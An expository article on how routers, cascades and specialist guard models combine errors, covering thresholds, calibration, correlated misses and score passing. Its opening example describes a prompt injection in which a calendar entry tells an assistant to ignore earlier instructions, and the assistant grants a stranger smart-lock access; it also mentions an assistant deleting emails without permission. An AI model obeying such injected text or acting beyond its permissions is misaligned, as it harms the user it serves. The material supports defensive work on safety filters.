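# Error compounding in cascades of routers and specialist safety models

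## How routers and specialist guard models are combined

A guard model is a machine-learning model that classifies inputs or outputs of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Companies use guard models to block dangerous requests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, and to withhold dangerous answers. Many of these filters work in stages. In some, a router selects one or more later models for each input. These are usually specialists, which are guard models trained for one kind of harm or input, with a threshold set for it. Other filters are cascades, in which a model that uses little compute decides some inputs and passes the rest to a stronger model that uses more, a step called escalation. Either design can misroute an input by sending it to a model less suited to it than another available one, or by letting it bypass all of them, and later stages often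 cannot correct the error.

### One conversation, two specialists

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, print a conversation that is hard to route. A user asks an AI assistant for the details of a doctor's appointment in an online calendar. The text of the calendar entry contains a command to ignore all earlier instructions and give a friend named Amy permanent access to a smart lock. The assistant reads the entry and calls the tool that grants the access. In the benchmark this conversation carries a label for agent safety, because the assistant obeyed text that came back from a tool, and another for cyberattack, because someone gained lasting access to a lock without the user's consent. (It has a third label too, for non-violent unethical behavior.)

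Suppose a filter has one specialist for agent safety and one for cybersecurity (all numbers here are invented). The router gives agent safety a probability of 0.55, cybersecurity 0.35, and "no specialist needed" 0.10. The filter therefore sends the conversation to the agent-safety specialist, which returns a score of 0.62. The builder set that specialist's threshold at 0.70 because harmless logs of tool use often score around 0.6, so the verdict is "safe" and Amy keeps her access. The cybersecurity specialist would have flagged the conversation, with a score of 0.90 against a threshold of 0.60.

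The router's top choice, agent safety, was one of the correct labels. The miss came from hard routing, which acts on the router's top choice and discards its probabilities, so 0.55 became 1 and 0.35 became 0. Soft routing uses the probabilities. One version weights the specialists' scores by them, which gives 0.55 × 0.62 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0, or about 0.66. The builder has to set a new threshold to decide whether this combined score counts as a flag, because neither 0.70 nor 0.60 is suitable. Another version runs every specialist to which the router gives a probability of at least 0.30 and flags the conversation if any of them does. This catches the smart-lock case, but it requires a second model run and adds a second chance of a false alarm.

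A system can send a flagged query to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Why builders divide the work

Cost is the most obvious reason to combine routers with specialist guard models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every exchange with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. They instead use probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the main model. The main model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds very little to the cost. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute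 in some of the company's launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, and sends only that content to a slower model that reasons through a written policy. Speed also matters because a user may be waiting while the guard runs.

Definitions of harm also differ between domains. Mo and colleagues point out that an assistant that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule of agent safety but may not break any conventional rule about content or hacking. They argue that a single model has trouble learning all these boundaries at once, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy task interference. Cybersecurity requests are also hard to classify, because requests for help with an attack look much like requests for help with defense, and somewhat like ordinary coding requests.

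Splitting the work between a router and specialists can also make a system easier to maintain. A conventional classifier learns its policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. In RouteGuard, the router-and-specialist system that Mo and colleagues built, adding a domain requires one new specialist and an update to the router, while the existing specialists stay frozen. But every addition therefore changes the router, which could then send inputs from the old domains to different specialists.

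### Three arrangements, three kinds of routing error

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing from cascading by when the system chooses a model. A router chooses once, based on properties of the input. A cascade runs a smaller model first and escalates if the response seems insufficient, so it can base its decision on more information, including the smaller model's confidence. A system can also combine the two.

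RouteGuard routes inputs by topic. It groups 15 categories of harm into five domains, each with its own specialist. The router selects a set of domains for each input, and if the set is empty, the input takes the "null route" and bypasses every specialist. The final verdict is the union of the chosen specialists' reports. The correct set contains every domain in which the input has at least one real violation, so the router can err by adding a domain or by leaving one out. Adding a domain wastes a model run and risks a false alarm. Leaving one out is worse, because specialists are trained to answer "none" when the only violations are in other domains, so a harmful input sent to the wrong specialist is reported as clean. Omissions are easier to make when harms overlap, and 35.17% of the unsafe conversations in Mo and colleagues' benchmark fall into more than one category. One correct specialist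 is enough to block such a conversation if its score clears its threshold, which did not happen in the smart-lock case.

**Escalating by difficulty.** Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade that compares a probe's score with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Inputs scoring at or below τ₁ pass, and those at or above τ₂ are flagged. Inputs between the two go to a language model, which makes the final decision. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, neither a harmful request scored at 0.05 nor a harmless one scored at 0.95 reaches the language model, so the cascade passes the first and flags the second. Widening the gap between the thresholds takes more compute, but it reduces both kinds of error if the language model is more accurate than the probe.

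In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a separate component to choose between a small guard model and a large one. They call it a router, but it reads the small model's internal state, so the small model runs on every input and the system is closer to a cascade. The training label is 1 when the small model is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. In their example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the reply describes hiding it in a closet or a dumpster. The small model classifies the exchange as harmful and the large one correctly classifies it as safe, so keeping it on the small model is a routing error. Escalating an easy input is also an error. It usually just wastes computation, but the large model can also overturn a correct verdict. Oracle routing applies the labelling rule using the true answers, and is an upper bound for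 any real router that chooses between the same two models.

**Choosing sub-networks for each token.** A mixture-of-experts layer sits inside a single language model. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, the word or fragment of a word that the model processes as one unit. In an illustration from *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), the token "We" goes to experts 1 and 3 and the token "love" to experts 2 and 4. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the arithmetic. From the token's internal representation *x*, the router computes one score *s* per expert. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, the set *S*, and adds up their weighted outputs:

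$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models studied, keeps 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. Routing is soft among the experts in the selected set *S*, which are weighted by their scores, but the cutoff for entering *S* is hard. If *k*, the number of experts kept, is 2 and the three best scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the top two experts receive weights of about 0.52 and 0.48, and the third contributes nothing even though its score is almost as high.

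These experts have no assigned harm domain or threshold, so no label shows which of them was the right choice. Yoon and colleagues test a route by replacing the chosen experts with another set of the same size, keeping the rest of the model fixed, and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the next token of a known correct solution. A route is poor if another set gives that token a clearly higher probability, and their tests found such routes.

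### Scores and error rates

A score is the number a guard model attaches to an input, and the threshold is the value above which that number counts as a flag: a score of 0.73 is a flag at a threshold of 0.70 and a pass at 0.80. Guard models built from language models produce words, so the score takes an extra step. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the model's raw values, or logits, for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and rescale them into probabilities that sum to one:

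$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give 0.73.

The 0.73 can be read as a probability of harm only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. Among 100 inputs scored 0.7, about 70 should be harmful. If only 40 are, the model is overconfident. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. For example, one bin might hold 80 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 76 are right, and another might hold 20 with an average confidence of 0.75, of which 11 are right. The gaps are 0 and 0.20, so the expected calibration error is 0.04. Calibration matters a good deal for soft routing,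 which adds scores from different models as though they shared a scale.

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so more than half of its flags are wrong. Papers on detectors also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC measures only ranking, regardless of threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues warn in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) that a detector can rank well overall and still miss most attacks of one family at the threshold in use.

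### How a threshold is chosen

The common method starts from a budget for false alarms. The builder collects harmless inputs that played no part in training, scores them all, and puts the threshold where only the permitted share lies above it. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

where *C* is the harmless sample, α the budget and *Q* the quantile. For 200 prompts and a budget of 5%, about ten prompts end up above the threshold. For a budget of 1% only two do, so the position of the threshold rests on a couple of unusual prompts. Harmful examples play no part in the calculation. Recall at that threshold is whatever it turns out to be, and the builder has to measure it separately. (Papers often call this procedure "calibration" as well, which is a different thing from the agreement between scores and frequencies.)

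Kramár and colleagues instead give each kind of mistake a weight and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, which are labelled examples kept apart from training. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50 and a missed attack a weight of 5. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 gives 1% false alarms and 10% misses, while 0.5 gives 2% and 4%. The weighted errors are (50 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.10) / 55, about 0.018, and (50 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.04) / 55, about 0.022. The builder therefore chooses 0.6, although 0.5 would more than halve the misses. Lee and colleagues use neither method and set the threshold at 0.5 for both the verdict and the decision to escalate.

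A threshold from either fitting method carries over only to inputs that resemble the sample used to set it. A difference between the inputs a model was fitted on and those it now receives is called distribution shift. For example, a threshold that flagged 1% of short harmless questions might flag 8% of long harmless code files. Kramár and colleagues deliberately included this kind of shift in their tests. Their validation attacks are under 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts in the test set average more than 900,000.

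A guard's scores can also change when its inputs stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, consider a builder who sets a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and freezes it before an update replaces the underlying language model. If the update raised every score by 0.05, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but with a threshold of 0.70, every harmless prompt that used to score between 0.65 and 0.70 would become a false alarm. Shire and Kim say that a guard "fails closed" when its false positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" when the rate falls by half or more.

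Routing also introduces distribution shift. The inputs a router sends to a specialist may differ considerably from the clean, in-domain sample the builder used to set the specialist's threshold. Misrouted inputs are the extreme case because they come from outside the specialist's domain.

### The central question

In the smart-lock example, the filter discarded the router's score of 0.35 for cybersecurity and the specialist's score of 0.62, which was only 0.08 below the threshold for a flag. Score passing would give a later stage such scores along with the conversation. It would also require running another stage, fitting a new threshold, and relying on scores that may be badly calibrated. Discarding the scores does little harm if the router's score is 0.99 and it is nearly always right at that score, or if every plausible specialist would return the same verdict.

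Theory can show how error rates combine, but real systems may violate its assumptions. Controlled experiments on guard models address the question more directly, within the limits of their benchmarks. Experiments that change only the route inside a mixture-of-experts model give clean causal evidence, but the routers they study never issue a safety verdict. Benchmarks of routers that choose between language models measure how well those routers choose, mostly in terms of answer quality and price. Companies' reports cover real traffic but seldom isolate the effect of one stage. The most direct test is to compare two versions of the same pipeline at equal cost, one that passes scores between stages and one that passes only decisions.

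## How a routing error changes the final error rate

A specialist may flag a harmful input that the router sent to it by mistake, or miss one that the router sent correctly. The system's recall therefore depends on how often the router sends harmful inputs to each specialist and how often that specialist flags them.

### Recall as a sum over routes

Written out, the recall *R* of the system is

$$R = \sum_{r} P(r \mid \text{harmful}) \times R_r$$

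where *r* is a route, *P*(*r* | harmful) is the share of harmful inputs that the router sends along it, and *R*ᵣ is the recall of the model at its end, measured on the harmful inputs that arrive there. If the router can choose several specialists at once, each possible set of specialists counts as a route. A route that bypasses every specialist has a recall of zero.

Suppose 1,000 harmful messages arrive (again, the numbers are invented). The router sends 92% of them to the right specialist, which catches 90% of those it receives. The other 8% go to a wrong specialist, which catches 15%. The right specialist catches 920 × 0.90 = 828 messages and the wrong one catches 80 × 0.15 = 12, so the system's recall is 84.0%. Of the 160 misses, 92 occur at the right specialist and 68 follow a routing error. The 8% of messages that are misrouted therefore account for 43% of the misses. Soft routing would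 recover some of those 68 misses if the right specialist was the router's close second choice.

A builder might respond by raising the router's accuracy to 97%, or by raising the right specialist's recall to 95%.

| Version | Misses on the right route | Misses on the wrong route | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 68 | 84.0% |
| Better router (97%) | 97 | 25.5 | 87.75% |
| Better specialist (95%) | 46 | 68 | 88.6% |
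| Both | 48.5 | 25.5 | 92.6% |

Improving the specialist catches slightly more messages than improving the router by the same amount, even though a routing error cuts the chance of detection from 90% to 15%. One extra point of router accuracy sends ten more messages to the right specialist, which yields 7.5 more catches. One extra point of specialist recall applies to all 920 correctly routed messages and yields 9.2. A point of router accuracy would yield more only if the router's accuracy were below 75%, the gap between the two specialists' recall. The points may not be equally hard to gain, though. Raising router accuracy from 92% to 97% means removing five-eighths of the router's errors, while raising specialist recall from 90% to 95% means removing half of the specialist's.

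The table also assumes that the 50 extra messages the better router sends to the right specialist are as easy to judge as the rest. They may be harder, because messages that the current router misroutes may be vague or disguised, which would make them difficult for the specialist to classify too. If the right specialist caught only half of those 50 messages, recall would rise to 85.75%, and the gain would be less than half of that in the table. A builder can check this before paying for a new router by running the right specialist on a sample of messages that the current router misroutes.

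Another way to raise the system's recall is to improve how specialists handle messages they receive by mistake. If they caught 50% of the harmful ones instead of 15%, recall would rise by 2.8 percentage points with no change to the router. But the specialists would then have to learn something about harms outside their own domains, which would make them less specialized.

The same sum gives the false positive rate, with harmless messages in place of harmful ones. If 90% of harmless messages go to models that flag 1% of them, and 10% go to models that flag 8%, the system flags 1.7% overall. Nearly half of those false alarms come from the 10% of messages sent to the second group of models.

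### When every stage must agree

A cascade in which each stage can permanently clear an input is a special case of this sum. Every route that ends early has a recall of zero, so the only remaining term is a product, for the inputs that every stage sends onward.

The best-known example is a face detector from 2001. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, wanted to find faces in ordinary photographs at 15 frames per second. Their detector examines small windows of the image at many positions and sizes, and almost none of those windows contain a face. Each stage either rejects a window or sends it to a slightly more complex stage, and a window counts as a face only if it survives them all. With *K* stages, the detection rate *D* (the recall) and the false positive rate *F* are

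$$D = \prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i, \qquad F = \prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i$$

where *dᵢ* and *fᵢ* are the rates of stage *i*. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces keep about 90% overall, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. If each stage also lets through 30% of the non-faces, only about six in a million survive, since 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶. Mediocre stages can thus make a very selective detector, provided that each one loses almost no faces.

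The losses add up, however. The detector that Viola and Jones built had 32 stages, and if each had kept 99% of faces, the whole detector would have kept only 72%, so the early stages had to keep a larger share. The first stage used two features, rejected about 60% of non-faces and kept close to 100% of faces. In a separate test, a cascade of ten small classifiers was about as accurate as one large classifier with the same total number of features, and almost ten times faster.

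The product rule is exact here, whether or not the stages make similar mistakes, because Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on the examples that reach it. Early stages reject the easy non-faces, so later stages receive harder examples. A late stage therefore has a higher false positive rate in the cascade than it would on random windows, at the same detection rate. A builder who tests each stage separately on a general sample and multiplies the results also assumes that the stages err independently.

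No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If the first stage of a safety filter clears 8% of harmful inputs, the system's recall cannot exceed 92%, even with a perfect model behind it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second. In the two-threshold cascade of Kramár and colleagues, the share of harmful inputs that score at or below the lower threshold sets this cap. GuardChain, a cascade of guard models, provides a measured example.

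This cap is easy to overlook in operation. A team that reviews only the inputs reaching its strong second model might find that the model catches 99% of the harmful ones, but the team won't see the harmful inputs that the first stage cleared. To estimate the loss, the team has to send a random sample of cleared inputs to the second model or have people label them. A stage that can permanently flag an input sets a minimum false positive rate for the whole cascade.

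### Errors that occur together

Often the only figures a builder has are the separate test results for each model. Multiplying them is correct if the errors are independent among harmful inputs, and separately among harmless ones. If not, the formulas need a correction, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives in terms of covariance. For two models with recall *R*₁ and *R*₂,

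$$R_{\text{both}} = R_1R_2 + c, \qquad R_{\text{either}} = 1 - \left[(1-R_1)(1-R_2) + c\right]$$

The first formula applies when both models must flag an input to block it, and the second applies when a flag from either model is enough. The covariance *c* is positive if the models tend to catch and miss the same harmful inputs.

If two models each have 90% recall and both must flag an input, multiplying their recalls gives a combined recall of 81%. This underestimates the true figure if they miss exactly the same inputs, since combined recall is then 90%. If they never miss the same input, it is 80%, so the product is slightly too high. For false positives, shared errors make the product too optimistic. If each model flags 10% of harmless inputs, the product is 1%, but the actual rate is 10% when both flag the same ones.

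When either model may flag, positive correlation between their errors lowers recall instead. Fanshawe and colleagues give the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors were independent, a second test would raise recall to 99%, but it missed the same cancer the first missed, so recall stayed at 90%. That figure is very uncertain because there were only ten cancers. The correlation among the 1,299 patients without cancer is better established, and it reduced false positives. Of these patients, 86.4% tested negative both times, compared with the 81.1% expected if errors were independent.

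*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports similar measurements for language models that judge whether an AI agent's proposed action should go ahead. Two such judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that a filter should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2% (29 actions). The second judge therefore caught only about half of what the first had missed, although it caught nearly 90% overall. When one judge was paired with a layer of fixed rules, both missed 1.3% of the actions, much closer to the roughly 1.4% expected from independent errors.

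*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second has higher recall among people who tested positive on the first and lower recall among those who tested negative. A strong guard model will therefore have lower recall than on its benchmark when it re-examines what a similar but weaker model has cleared, and higher recall when it re-examines what that model has flagged.

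Adding more layers does not remove the problem. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for guardrails, considers an event that weakens all layers at once, such as an attack on a gap in their common training data. Suppose this event has probability at most γ, and the layers otherwise miss independently with probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and so on. In the worst case, all layers fail during the event, so the chance of a joint miss is at most γ plus the product of the ε's. With γ at 2% and three layers that each miss 10%, this upper bound is 2.1%. A fourth such layer lowers it only to 2.01%, and no number of layers lowers it below 2%. The true rate may be lower than the bound, but a builder can't prove that without reducing γ. *SAGE* therefore recommends layers that differ in vendor, training data and type of input.

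Negative correlation also occurs. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two coronavirus tests. A PCR test detects the virus, while an antibody test detects an immune response that can take weeks to develop, by which time the virus may be gone. Requiring both tests to be positive would miss many infected people whom one of them detects. A filter would have the same weakness if one stage recognized plainly worded attacks, another recognized encoded ones, and both had to flag. If a flag from either stage were enough, the filter could catch both kinds of attack.

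### What a score means on the wrong route

The sum over routes takes each specialist's recall as given, so it does not explain why a good specialist does so badly on inputs that belong on another route. One possible reason is that the builder set the specialist's threshold for a different mix of inputs.

Suppose that 30% of a specialist's usual inputs are harmful, and that its scores are well calibrated on them. Of the inputs that the router sends there by mistake, only 2% are harmful. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe how to correct a score for such a change. If π is the old base rate (the share of inputs that are harmful), π′ the new one and *p* the score, Bayes' rule gives

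$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

With π = 0.30, π′ = 0.02 and *p* = 0.70, the numerator is about 0.047 and the denominator about 0.467, so the corrected probability is 0.10. In odds form, the base rate falls from 3:7 to 1:49, a factor of 21, and the odds for every score fall by the same factor. A score of 0.70 has odds of 7:3, which become 1:9. A misrouted input would need a score of 0.98 from the specialist to have a real 70% chance of harm.

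The score can also be lower than the actual probability of harm. If an earlier stage escalates mostly suspicious inputs, perhaps 60% of what arrives is harmful. An input that scores 0.50 then has a 0.78 probability of being harmful, and a builder who wants to block anything above 70% but leaves the threshold at 0.70 will let it through.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data in which only the base rate changed. They trained a neural network on two equally common classes and applied it to test sets in which one class made up 10%. The network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without the correction and 94.0% when the correction used the true base rate. The new base rate is usually unknown, so they also give a way to estimate it without labels. Their procedure starts from the old rate, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the new rate, and repeats until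 the rate settles. It estimated 14.7% instead of 10%, and correcting with that estimate gave 93.6% accuracy.

This correction works only if the original scores are well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibration first. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction does not change the size of an error in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). For example, if the specialist gives a score of 0.70 when the true probability is 0.60, the corrected figures are 0.10 and 0.067. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 3, but the corrected score overstates the risk by half.

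### When the inputs themselves differ

The correction assumes, as Saerens and colleagues state, that only the proportions of harmful and harmless inputs have changed, and that the inputs within each class are like those seen before. Under that assumption, recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold stay the same, because each is measured within a single class. The share of flags that are correct does change. With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, about 89% of flags are correct when 30% of inputs are harmful, but only 27% are correct when 2% of inputs are harmful. A change of base rate therefore cannot explain why recall fell from 90% to 15% on the wrong route in the example of the 1,000 messages. The harmful messages on that route must differ, in ways that affect the specialist's output, from those on which it had 90% recall.

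We should expect this from a router. Saerens and colleagues point out that their assumption holds if examples are selected by class alone, but a router selects them by content. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes a change in base rates from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of harm for any given input stays the same. Routing can produce covariate shift, since sending a message to the wrong model doesn't change how harmful the message is. A perfect specialist, one that gave the true probability of harm for every possible message, would then need no correction, and applying one would turn a correct 0.70 into a wrong 0.10. Real specialists are not perfect, especially on kinds of input that were rare or absent in their training.

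A router might send a request for help forging a prescription to a cybersecurity specialist. In the specialist's training data, messages without any code or mention of computers were nearly always harmless, so it gives this one a score of 0.05. The base-rate correction would lower that to about 0.0025, which is even further from the truth. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because a threshold low enough to catch this request would also flag a large share of harmless messages. A specialist trained like RouteGuard's, to report only violations in its own domain, would correctly output "none".

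### Calibrated on average, wrong on one route

An overall check of the specialist's calibration on live traffic can miss such problems. Suppose a specialist gives 2,000 inputs a score of 0.05, and 100 of them, or 5%, turn out to be harmful. The specialist is perfectly calibrated on these inputs as a group. But 50 of them arrived through a routing error, and 40 of those 50 (80%) are harmful. Of the other 1,950, only 60 (about 3%) are harmful. The score is slightly too high for the correctly routed inputs and far too low for the misrouted ones, and the two errors cancel out in the overall check.

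*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the same situation in medicine, with a predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, a stricter property that rules this out by requiring scores to match frequencies within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. For a routed system, the groups could be the routes, or inputs on which the router's confidence was low. The misrouted inputs cannot serve as a group in live use, because if the system could identify them, it would have routed them correctly.

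There is good evidence that improving calibration overall can do little for the worst-calibrated group. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) compared several calibration methods on 11 public datasets. Isotonic regression, a standard method, achieved the best overall calibration but reduced the worst error across groups by only 9.6% on average. The paper's own method, also called MCGrad, came second on overall calibration and reduced the worst group error by 56.1%. It trains a set of decision trees to correct a model's scores, using the original score and other features of each input, and repeats the process on the corrected scores until results on separate validation data stop improving. Users do not have to define the groups in advance. In a guard pipeline, the features could include the route taken and the router's probabilities, if the pipeline keeps them.

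Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live comparisons on 27 of them, it beat Platt scaling, a simpler correction that treats all groups alike, on 24. This shows that group-level correction can work at scale, but the models were classifiers for Meta's own products, so the result doesn't show how much specialists behind a router would gain. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, calibration error fell for 86% of them but rose by at least 7.6% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most cases to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, including training and test sets that clearly came from different populations. A guard pipeline faces the same risk whenever its router changes, because each specialist then receives a different mix of inputs. The correction then needs new labelled examples from every route, including harmful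 inputs that the specialist scored too low to flag.

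## What a hard decision discards, and when that matters

Suppose a message could belong to either of two domains of harm, and the filter flags any message with a probability of harm above 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The router gives specialist A a probability of 0.55 and specialist B 0.45. A would score the message 0.2 and B would score it 0.9. Hard routing runs only A, so the message passes. Soft routing weights each specialist's probability by the router's:

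$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, k)$$

Here *x* is the message, *P*(*k* | *x*) is the router's probability that it belongs to domain *k*, and *P*(harm | *x*, *k*) is the score from that domain's specialist. The sum is 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.515, so the filter flags the message.

### What the weighted score assumes

The formula is exact if every message belongs to one domain and each specialist's score is the true probability of harm for a message in its domain. But the router rated A as the more likely domain for this message, so B may be scoring material unlike anything in its training data. The weighted score is useful only if B's 0.9 is still informative about harm in such messages.

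B's score may be too high, perhaps because a few words in the message are common in B's harmful training examples. If B should have given the message 0.3, the weighted score would be 0.245, so hard routing was right to allow the message and soft routing raised a false alarm. B can also make soft routing miss a harmful message by being too confident that it is harmless. If A gives a harmful message 0.85 and B gives it 0.02, hard routing flags it, but the weighted score is about 0.48, so soft routing lets it through.

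In a system like RouteGuard, whose specialists flag only violations in their own domains, that kind of miss would follow from the design, because a very low score from B would not rule out other harms. A message with a violation in any domain is harmful, so its probability of harm can't be lower than the highest specialist score. An average can be lower, so it is the wrong way to combine the scores. RouteGuard flags a message if any chosen specialist does, which fits such scores better.

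The weights also need to depend on the message. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proves, for combinations of text-generating models, that no fixed set of weights can bring the worst-case error below a certain level when the mix of domains is unknown. It also proves that some input-dependent set of weights has a guarantee that holds for every mix, though a real router may not find it.

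### Lost information and changed decisions

The data-processing inequality is a basic result of information theory. If *H* is whether a message is harmful, *S* is a stage's score, and *D* is a decision computed from *S* alone, then

$$I(H; D) \le I(H; S)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, is the average reduction in uncertainty about *H*, in bits. No processing of a score can add information about harm, and thresholding usually removes some.

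Suppose an early stage gives messages well-calibrated scores of 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 equally often. Each score carries an average of 0.36 bits of information about whether the message is harmful. A verdict at a threshold of 0.5 carries only 0.19 bits, so it discards nearly half the information. But if this stage makes the final decision, the error rate is 25% with either the score or the verdict, because the decision depends only on which side of 0.5 the score falls. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, relate error rates to the remaining uncertainty through bounds, which allow the same error rate at different levels of uncertainty.

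The lost information matters when a later stage could have used it. A second stage might be right 80% of the time and err independently of the first. If it receives only the first stage's verdict, which is right 75% of the time, it does best to always use its own answer, and the error rate is 20%. If it receives the score, it can accept the first stage's answer when the score is 0.05 or 0.95, where that answer is wrong only 5% of the time, and use its own answer when the score is 0.45 or 0.55. The error rate then falls to 12.5%. But if the second stage is right 99% of the time, it should always use its own answer, and the score makes no difference.

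The inequality limits a stage that sees only the score. A guard model that rereads the whole message has all the information that went into the score, so in principle the score adds nothing. But the score can still help if the guard model misses something the earlier model detected.

### One bit or a likelihood ratio

Engineers studied a similar problem in sensor networks long before guard models existed. In tandem detection, each detector in a chain takes its own noisy measurement, combines it with a message from the previous detector, and sends a message to the next. The last one decides whether a signal is present. A message can be a one-bit verdict or a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence so far if the signal is present divided by its probability if the signal is absent. If the measurements are independent given whether the signal is present, passing the likelihood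 ratio loses no information relevant to the decision, because the next detector can multiply it by the ratio for its own measurement.

Tarighati and Jaldén (2014), in *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions*, compare the two. In one of their test cases, each measurement is +1 or −1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that receives one bit uses it to move its own threshold. After a "yes", the second detector also answers "yes" if its measurement is above −0.83. After a "no", it needs a measurement above +0.83. Working through their formulas gives these error rates:

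| Detectors in the chain | Passing a verdict | Passing the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 1.3% |

Passing only verdicts still gives about three-quarters of the improvement with two detectors, while with five it leads to more than three times as many errors as passing the full score. But in simulations by Tarighati and Jaldén, four-bit messages (16 levels) performed almost as well as the full score in chains of up to ten detectors.

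Error also depends on how the detectors are arranged. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008) proves that error can fall exponentially as detectors are added to a tree of limited depth, and notes that this does not seem to hold for a chain. Specialists that all send their outputs to one final stage resemble the shallow tree.

These figures probably overstate how much a safety filter would gain, because each detector in the chain adds a new measurement, while guard models usually all process the same message.

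### Chow's rule

A stage can escalate instead of issuing a doubtful verdict. C. K. Chow analyzed this choice in 1970 for classifiers that can abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states his rule that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

Suppose a missed attack has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and an escalation 0.5. For a message with probability of harm *p*, allowing it has an expected loss of 10*p* and flagging it 1 − *p*. Escalating has a lower expected loss than either when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.5. The result is a two-threshold cascade like the one Kramár and colleagues describe, with thresholds that follow from the losses. The thresholds are not symmetrical around 0.5 because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

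A builder who cannot assign a loss to escalation can instead limit the share of inputs that escalate, or the error rate on the rest. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form in all these cases. They also show that the score used to decide what to escalate only has to rank inputs correctly by expected loss. A badly calibrated score can therefore be good enough for this decision, even though it would distort a weighted sum, which uses the actual values.

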